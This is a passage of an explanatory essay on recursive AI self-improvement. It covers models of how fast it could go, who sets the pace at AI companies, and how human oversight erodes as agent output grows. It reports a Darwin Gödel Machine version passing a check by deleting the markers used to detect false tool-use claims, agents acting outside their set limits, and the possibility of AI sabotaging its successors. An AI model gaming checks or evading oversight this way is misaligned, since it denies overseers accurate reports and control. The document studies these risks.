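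In that trial, the same people chose the research questions and judged the answers. The test is demanding because a paper's authors know their subject very well, but they might also prefer work that resembles their own. Two case studies are too few to give a success rate. Still, the agents' trouble with choosing hypotheses is consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly assists.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, automated more of the improvement process. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model with software that gives it tools and instructions. The agent changes its own software, and the system tests each new version on programming problems and adds the working versions to an archive. The system then picks a version from the archive to modify next. It need not pick the best one so far, so it can return to an unpromising version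 that later turns out to be useful.

Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another coding test. Versions without the archive, or without the ability to improve the agent making the changes, did worse. The improvement is recursive in a limited sense, because an agent that is better at coding should also be better at changing its own code.

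The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the agent improved only the software around it. People also chose the tests, the rule for selecting versions and the number of rounds. The choice of test mattered. When the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one version got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect those claims.

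Fan and colleagues divided the work the same way in their self-editing experiments. The model chose which of its own weights to change, while people chose the mathematics problems and the scoring. In all three cases the AI was largely free to choose how to reach a goal but had no say in what counted as reaching it. Trials like these are a good test of whether an AI can improve a score, but they cannot show whether it would choose something worth improving.

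### The four meanings of driving

AI probably writes most of the code at Anthropic, but it is much less clear that it does most of the research. Claude leads about a quarter of the research, as estimated by Anthropic's own models. On METR's central figures, the AI help added since October 2025 accounts for about 40 per cent of the speed. It would account for more than half only near the top of METR's range.

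People still make most of the important choices. OpenAI's researchers set the priorities for their automated intern, and in the trials people chose the problems and the tests. The human share of choices is the least well measured of the four, because a company could count every proposal a person approved as a human choice. METR had access to internal documents about autonomous contributions, but the public version of its report gives no breakdown by stage of training.

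People can also still stop the work, at least in that the companies control the chips and pay for the training runs. Nothing in METR's public findings suggests that Claude could carry on improving Anthropic's models without people.

This resembles the stage Yudkowsky expected before human level, when an AI does a significant part of the work but progress still depends on its programmers. Legg's claim is about a later stage, and in September 2026 he thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived. If AI already contributes about 40 per cent of one company's progress, it could contribute most of that progress by the time Legg would call a system human-level, even if people still choose the experiments.

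## How fast self-improvement could go once it begins

Legg's second and third claims were that the machine would probably improve itself once people had scaled it up, and that nobody could say how fast. Economists and AI researchers have since modeled this process, and the results of most models depend on whether each improvement speeds up or delays the next.

In the METR note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve the term for AI development without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening at the leading companies. Legg's uncertainty was about how strong the feedback could become.

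### A loop on a fixed number of chips

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do every part of AI research, and it never buys another chip. If one of these systems finds a more efficient algorithm, the company can run these systems faster, run more of them, or run more capable ones, as Genewein and colleagues describe. Any of these gives the company more research effort to put into finding the next improvement.

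Software efficiency is how much a given amount of compute can achieve. When it doubles, the company in effect has twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. The balance between these two effects depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

The time between doublings follows in four steps:

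1. To double software efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips do research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, the doublings speed up, and if it is below 1, they slow down. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

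| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.3 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4.8 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 6 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 6 | 19.7 |
| Total | 24 months | 30 months | 59 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. With r at 1.2, the doubling time halves after every six doublings, so the equations imply infinitely many doublings within about 55 months. Toby Ord of Oxford University is not sure that anyone in the field expects this. He explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that researchers use such equations for the period before some limit takes effect.

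The starting speed can matter as much as r. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumed that AI able to replace a company's researchers would at first speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 32. If the first doubling took about three weeks instead of six months, five doublings at r = 0.7 would take just over seven months, even though each was slower than the last. At a threefold gain a year, roughly the recent pace, the same 32-fold improvement would take more than three years.

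A loop that is slowing down can therefore still produce a burst of very fast progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It also describes the opposite case, in which the loop has begun to amplify itself but nobody can see progress accelerating yet.

The doubling formula makes the strong assumptions that AI does all of the research, r never changes, and every improvement takes effect immediately. It also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research, with no shortage of chips for their experiments and no duplicated work. Finally, it assumes that all of the gains go into having more researchers of the same ability, which makes it underestimate the possible speed. Ord calls this scenario a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as a lower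 bound, since the AI could also spend some of its effort on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r directly, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to infer it from past growth in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If software efficiency has been growing steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which puts r at 1, the dividing line.

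Their figure for effort is a rough one. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips by about 3.3 times, but the companies do not publish how they divide their research spending. Estimates of software efficiency vary even more. The following table uses several that Cunningham and colleagues cite, keeping research effort at a tripling each year and the first doubling at six months:

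| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 82 years |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 30 months |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 25 months |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 17 months |

All of these are published estimates of roughly the same thing, and they lead to anything from a near standstill to an explosion.

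Earlier estimates span a similar range. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies by Erdil and others and by Eth and Davidson, which found that past software progress would not have kept accelerating with a constant number of researchers. In an automated loop the number of researchers grows, so progress could still accelerate. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models gave a substantial probability that r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill thought the data were weak and the models misspecified, and they wanted experiments instead.

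Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent. They then ran many simulations with random values for r, for the initial speed-up and for the distance to the limits of software. In about 60 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years did. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges they chose for the inputs, because they had little data to narrow those ranges.

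Other estimates from 2025 varied just as widely. Transformer reported that research based on interviews with AI researchers suggested automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. It also reported that Davidson thought capabilities could increase a thousandfold within one year.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The doubling formula describes full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the feedback that exists now could keep progress accelerating without any more people or chips. It could if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

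r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software)

They set r to 1 and measured capability with Epoch's benchmark index. A tenfold gain in effective compute has added about 15 points to that score, so the last quantity is about 6.5 (15 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). The middle quantity then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point must make research at least 15 per cent or so more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more productive by at least that much.

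The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

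That conclusion could easily change. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and each new point has probably been worth more than the last. In Anthropic's informal polls, the productivity gain staff reported doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in October. Five points at 15 per cent each would also double productivity, so if the newer model was less than five points better, these answers would put the company above the threshold. But METR gave the poll answers little weight.

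Whitfill and Cunningham, who helped write the longer paper, call its numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### If people still do a tenth of the work

Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the research and people do the rest. If the tasks must be done one after another and only people can do their part, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of ten. Because the speed-up is limited while each new improvement takes more work than the last, the loop eventually slows down even when r is well above 1.

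The outcome is very different if the company can use more AI to make up for scarce human work. For example, it might run 50 experiments because nobody has time to choose the best five. In this case, the standard model behind Kwa's estimate would raise AI work to the power 0.9 and human work to the power 0.1, then multiply the two. Progress then accelerates if r is above about 1.11.

| Division of the work, with r = 1.2 | Time for five doublings |
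|---|---|
| AI does everything | 24 months |
| People do a tenth, and more AI work can partly make up for it | 27 months |
| People do a tenth, and nothing can make up for it | 89 months |

The first doubling takes six months in every row. In the last row, the AI starts out ten times as fast as people at its own tasks, and its speed doubles whenever software efficiency does. The individual doublings take about 6, 9, 14, 22 and 39 months.

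A small human share of the work could make little difference or prevent an intelligence explosion altogether, depending on what the people do. If only they can tell a promising research direction from a hopeless one, extra AI work may just produce more hopeless experiments. If they mostly check code, extra automatic tests might do nearly as well.

People's share of the work probably would not stay at a tenth. Halving it would raise the limit from ten times the human pace to twenty. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one professor said that once AI could run whole research cycles, companies would try to remove the humans "by all means". Kwa's simple forecasting model, in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. The tasks still done by people would then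 limit the speed-up to a hundredfold.

### Chips for experiments

The most common objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training of its products. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training runs whose results never reached a product.

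Suppose the model again multiplies the inputs together, experiments count for half of research effort, and the number of experiments cannot grow. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies research effort by only 1.4. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26 per cent longer than the one before.

The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a training method needs half as much compute to reach the same result, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the dividing line for r goes back to 1. This works as long as researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments of the same size. If they have to test each idea on a model nearly as large as their best one, and that model keeps growing, the larger experiments use up the compute saved.

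In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether researchers and compute can replace each other by looking at how companies responded to changes in their relative prices. Their two specifications gave conflicting results. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

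Better algorithms may also help less if a company has a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithmic gains have been larger for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until the company had enough compute to use them. However, this pattern may only have arisen because companies were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for methods that worked best with a fixed amount of compute.

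In practice the number of chips would grow, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower than the software loop.

### Improvements that run out early

AI may speed up only the parts of research it is good at. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, agents seem to have found mostly the improvements that were easiest to reach. A company could therefore get many improvements in a short time and then very few.

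Cunningham and colleagues illustrate such "growth spurts" with a training process that has two parts, each using half of the compute. If AI makes one part need almost no compute but cannot improve the other, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have limits on how far they can improve. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

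A more capable successor might improve the parts its predecessor could not, or find an algorithm that doesn't need them. The loop continues only if the easy improvements make the next system good enough to find the harder ones.

Progress could also speed up only in narrow areas. AI is best at improving software when it can check the results automatically, as in programming and much of mathematics. The same loop might do little for judgement or other abilities that are hard to score. A shortage of good training data could have a similar effect, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. AI systems could make some of that data by designing new training tasks, but this is harder for work that nobody knows how to grade. An AI could therefore become far better than people at optimising algorithms without becoming significantly superhuman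 in Legg's sense.

### Duplicated work

A thousand researchers working at once usually achieve less than one researcher working a thousand times as long, because they repeat each other's work and cannot build on results that do not exist yet. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, then replacing 1,000 people with a million equally good AIs, a thousandfold increase, would make progress about 32 times as fast.

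However, duplication does not move the dividing line if r is estimated from past growth, because human research teams also duplicated each other's work as they grew, so the estimate already includes this loss. In the standard model, duplication makes both acceleration and deceleration milder. With the same penalty, five doublings would take 27 months instead of 24 at r = 1.2, and 41 months instead of 59 at r = 0.7.

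Past experience could still be misleading. Copies of the same AI may have the same ideas, so they might duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. But a company could use more efficient software to run each AI faster instead of running more of them, which would avoid the duplication that comes from adding researchers.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The doubling formula treats improvement as continuous, but an AI company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". It could be decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for training a large model from scratch, and seconds for rewriting the software around a model. He expects the very short cycles to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

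Ord proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to an infinite total. Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. If AIs took over the work of doubling computer speeds, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In the formula above, this corresponds to an infinite r, because each doubling takes no more work than the last.

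If no cycle of self-improvement can take less than three months, such an explosion is impossible. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the gains from each cycle kept increasing. If each three-month cycle only doubled capability, growth would be exponential, at 16-fold a year. In the example with r = 1.2, it takes about 27 months for the doubling time to fall to three months, roughly the length of a large training run. One run could deliver several doublings at once, but the AI could not use any of them for research until the run finished.

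Ord suggests that progress might be exponential at first, at a pace set by people. Its growth rate would rise as AI takes over and shortens the improvement loop. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, progress would be exponential again, but much faster, and eventually it would level off. Ord does not present this as reassuring, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

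Ord's analysis also implies that estimates of r can't settle whether growth will run away, because that depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress, and a company can measure only a short stretch of it. (Ord uses r for a different exponent, but 1 is the dividing line for both.) A value above 1 this year is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall next year as the easy improvements run out.

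### What more compute could buy

Legg's own reason for doubt is that more compute brings diminishing gains even with ideal algorithms. An AI that improves only its software, on fixed chips, has to stop improving once its algorithms are as good as they can be. If more compute then adds little intelligence, buying chips will not help much either.

Nobody knows how far today's algorithms are from the best possible ones. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after AI takes over the research. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, a millionfold gain would take just over four years. If only a thousandfold gain were possible, the loop would end after about 38 months. Ord adds that progress could stop well short of any theoretical limit, for example because neural networks or silicon chips have limits that other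 designs would not.

The evidence so far on additional compute is less discouraging than Legg feared. Across a very wide range of training compute, each tenfold increase has added about the same number of points to Epoch's index. The difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is a little over fifteen points.

Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends partly on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo (chess skill) ratings have risen at a roughly constant rate. The same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Equal increases in an "intelligence" score could therefore matter more and more, or less and less, as the score rises.

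The speed of the self-improvement loop depends on how much each step adds to research, which Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, leave open. If every new ability takes exponentially more effective compute, progress will be slow, but if abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. They say that recursive improvement could in principle make growth faster still, and that nobody knows when frictions would begin to slow it down. Legg wrote a shorter version of this in 2011.

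### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from AI companies and universities. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming and then does more and more research by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

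Limited compute came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute thought companies could solve the problem by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can easily generate thousands.

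Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and they can see unreleased systems. But their companies need investors to believe in rapid progress, and people who already believe in it are more likely to join. At universities, by contrast, one participant said that a researcher who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

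The interviews are better evidence of the arguments researchers use than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some participants through personal connections or other participants. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

In the same summer, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20 per cent from the experts and 8 per cent from the forecasters. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and might have tripled. That estimate covers only one company, so it does not settle the forecast, but the forecasters' 8 per cent now looks low.

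## Who controls the pace

Legg expected people to take the first human-level AI far beyond human level. Even if he was right, they would control the pace only if they were free to slow down. The head of a leading AI company can apparently want a slower pace and not get it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to develop AI more slowly, while his own company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

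### The decisions that set the speed

Several decisions inside and around an AI company affect how quickly its systems improve, and different people take them.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend | Executives and the board, within what investors, lenders and customers will pay for | The chips and staff available for everything else |
| How to divide the chips | Executives and research managers | The shares for training, experiments, AI research agents and customers |
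| When to start a large training run | Executives and research leaders | When the next model arrives |
| Whether to use a new model internally | The company, often before outsiders know the model exists | How soon the model helps to build its successor |
| Whether to release the model | The company, sometimes after outside testing | Revenue, and what rivals and the public can see |

Releases get the most public attention but may matter least for the pace of research. The leaders of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister on 30 November 2026, warning, according to Inc. Russia, that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A company could postpone a release as a precaution while the same model kept writing code for its successor. The delay might speed up research slightly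 by freeing chips that would have served customers. Restricting internal use would slow research at once, without any customer noticing.

Spending on AI agents has become a large part of the second decision. AISI's leaders reported that the agents OpenAI's researchers used in September would have cost, at public prices, about twice the researchers' pay, excluding stock awards. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the agents that write code, design experiments and produce training data also run on chips, and that every leading company has bought far more capacity for them since 2025. He describes the resulting improvement as "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal". If so, a finance director who halved the budget for agents would slow research even if every training run went ahead unchanged.

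According to AISI's *Technical primer*, also published on 30 November, people still make all of these decisions and set the research priorities. So the people at each company set its speed, at least formally. It is harder to say whether they could choose a much lower speed.

### What happened when companies tried to slow down

OpenAI stopped parts of its work twice in 2026 after AI agents acted outside the limits it set for them. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until the 28th. In September it paused more broadly. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter thezvi,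 in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model.

These pauses are good evidence that people could still stop the work, because OpenAI made both decisions itself, at a commercially awkward time, and the training stopped. They are weaker evidence that people could slow the field, because Anthropic completed two training runs at around the time its main rival was pausing. The Indian Express's list of internal Anthropic models includes one that finished training in August or September and another that finished in September or October. The second may have finished after Amodei's own call for a slowdown.

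Amodei asked the whole industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. His company, Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside it. But Anthropic would not slow down alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position a few days before Amodei's essay. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* his principle that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. He favoured continuing to build more capable systems while strengthening oversight, and a coordinated slowdown when companies need time to build that confidence. Under this principle, whoever judges how confident to be sets the pace, and at present that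 is the company doing the research.

Some people doubted the motive for these appeals. Anthropic had already asked in June for the world to have an option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* pointed out that any market leader would like its competitors to stop catching up, though it judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. In September OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, The Indian Express reports, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. Support from rivals makes the cynical explanation less convincing, since a joint slowdown would leave them behind the leader for longer. But a company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown until there is an agreement to sign.

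### Why one company cannot slow the field

Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both are moving at the same speed. The rival catches up in six months if the leader stops, or in a year if the leader halves its pace. Until then, the world's most capable AI improves more slowly than it would have, and afterwards the rival sets the pace.

A company in second place has even less influence. It can stop for a year without delaying the next record-breaking model, unless its competition was making the leader go faster. To slow the frontier, all the companies near it would have to slow down.

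A company that has pulled ahead because its AI is better at research can slow down more without losing its lead. If it moves at twice its rivals' speed, it can halve its pace and stay just as far ahead. METR's findings do not show whether Anthropic has this option, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and not with its rivals, which may also have sped up.

Competition can keep AI companies moving faster than any of them wants. Each might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but still prefer racing to slowing down alone. Anthropic has told investors something similar. On thezvi's reading of the filing, its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A board that accepts this reasoning has a strong reason not to slow down, even though it has the authority to.

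Anthropic's financial commitments add to the pressure not to slow down. It has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by thezvi's count, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, its revenue would take nearly 12 years to equal those commitments. Some of the contracts run only until 2033, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and a long slowdown in improving its models would make that harder. A short one looks affordable, since Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, according to thezvi.

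New shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to speed up. Seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, while a trust elects most of the board, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The founders could therefore approve a slowdown that every other shareholder opposed. Those shareholders could still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its next chips. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company also warned investors, in its listed risks, that using AI in its own research might advance its models faster than its ability to make them safe.

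A government can slow all the AI companies in its country together, which no company can do. In the United States, Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin works through the votes after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so with every Democrat in favor it would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at the current level of concern, although he cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He has more hope for narrower measures, such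 as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.

Even a strict American law would leave companies elsewhere free to continue, so a global slowdown requires international agreement. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants developers to be open about risks and independent experts to check how they manage them. Few governments would object to the principle, but each would want to know whether the others' companies were following it. That would be hard to check, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile test.

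### Keeping the authority and losing the control

Someone has formal control of a decision if others recognise their right to make it and will carry it out. To have effective control, they must also understand the choice well enough to make it on their own judgement, and be able to live with the consequences of choosing differently. OpenAI had both kinds of control in August 2026, because its staff recognised a problem, stopped the training and went back to it later.

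A company could lose effective control simply because its AI produces more work than people can check. According to AISI's letter, the average OpenAI researcher at the start of 2026 directed AI agents that did about half a working day's work each day. By the time of the letter, the agents did nearly six eight-hour days' work each day. These numbers are rough, because much of the letter's data comes from the companies' own estimates.

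Suppose that checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, and that a researcher can spend two hours a day checking.

| Agents' work per researcher each day | Time needed to check all of it | Share checked in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half a working day | 24 minutes | 100% |
| 6 working days | 4.8 hours | 42% |
| 12 working days | 9.6 hours | 21% |
| 72 working days | 58 hours | 3.5% |

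The last row shows what another twelvefold rise would bring. The real burden of checking depends on the kind of work. A small code change that passes good automatic tests may need only a glance, while the only reliable way to check a surprising result about training might be to repeat the experiment.

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check agents' work in time. He suggested judging oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. This is a better test than the share of work people read, because a team that reads very little but catches serious faults within an hour may be safer than one that reads half the work but takes a month to catch them. Slow detection also matters more as development speeds up. If a fault takes a month to find, a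 company moving twice as fast will have built twice as much on top of it.

### Automating the review or slowing the work

AI could do some of the checking as well. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day, ten of which contain a serious flaw. An AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of the flawed changes and 5 per cent of the sound ones. People then have to examine about 59 changes a day instead of 1,000, and one flaw gets through. Most companies would be very happy with that result, and people checking all 1,000 changes without AI might well miss more.

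It is much harder to find out whether the reviewer is as good as it seems. Only about one in 940 unflagged changes contains a flaw, so if people also examined 20 of them at random each day, they would find a flaw roughly every 47 days. If the reviewer started missing twice as many flaws, months could pass before anyone had good evidence of it. People would find out sooner if they planted known flaws.

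The missed flaws may also be of the same kind, because a reviewer built from the same model as the agents could share their blind spots. AISI's leaders warned that errors missed by AI checkers could affect later generations of models. In their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues call using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem and report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. They also consider a worse case, in which an AI with the wrong goals deliberately corrupts the development of its successors. Success at catching accidental mistakes would be little reassurance against such sabotage.

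The other reply is to slow down until people can keep up. Nothing technical prevents this. A company could limit each researcher to as much agent work as she can review, and OpenAI's two pauses suggest that a company will accept some delay when the danger is clear enough. But a permanent limit would set the company back more than a pause of a few weeks, and rivals without one would gain on it every month. Slowing down would preserve effective control inside a company, provided competition allowed it.

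People could also gradually come to defer to AI because its judgement is better. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. An executive who overrules such a system will usually waste computing power. After a few expensive failures she may stop overruling it, and her successors may never try. She could still cancel any training run, but she couldn't tell on her own which ones to cancel.

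Ball described something similar in early 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He imagined a racing car that learns to fly by itself. The people at the wheel can explain what the car did, and they steer it with a joystick that the car built.

Finally, people might lose the skills they would need to carry on without AI. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. On METR's central figures, giving up the AI help added since late 2025 would reduce Anthropic's pace by about 40 per cent, a painful loss, but the company could still do research. If nobody had trained a model by hand for several years, the same decision might stop research altogether. Safeguards could stop too because, as Ball points out, every leading company relies on AI to monitor its agents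 and protect its networks. A company could keep some ability to work without AI by having one group regularly work without agents, as long as it was willing to accept slower results.

The best argument for slowing down early is that it is easier to build the means to slow AI development before it reaches full speed. Paul Christiano, whose prediction of gradual progress supports Legg's order of events, now sits on the OpenAI committee that governs safety and security across the company. Speaking for himself, Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it will matter most. He also puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people were to build AI as fast and as easily as they could, though the argument for slowing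 down early doesn't depend on that estimate.

### The companies' own warning lines

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written thresholds that are supposed to tell them when AI has changed the pace of AI research. Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it says how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

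- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- This acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition of dramatic acceleration. METR published its assessment a few days later. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already met the definition.

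She may be right, though the wording leaves room for argument. METR compared the recent pace with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If a company averaged 10 points a year on an index but managed 12 during its best stretch, a new pace of 20 would be twice the average but only 1.7 times the best. But the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so an honest forecast might meet the condition even if the measurements fell a little short.

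The threshold also comes late for noticing how much the researchers depend on AI. Progress also depends on chips, so doubling the overall pace takes much more than twice the researchers' labour. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly four to nine times as much. By the time the overall pace has doubled, people's ability to review the work may have been falling behind for months.

OpenAI sets a higher threshold than Anthropic for the speed of AI progress. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has a separate category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can carry out AI research entirely by itself. One sign of that would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A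 company moving three times as fast as before would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

Both companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. ETV Bharat reports that the analysis Sam McCandlish promised in November is also meant to cover where Anthropic stands against its policy.

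OpenAI has offered a measurement that would be harder to argue about. It published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figures could help the industry to pace itself, according to thezvi. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from a model's text predictions:

perplexity = e^loss

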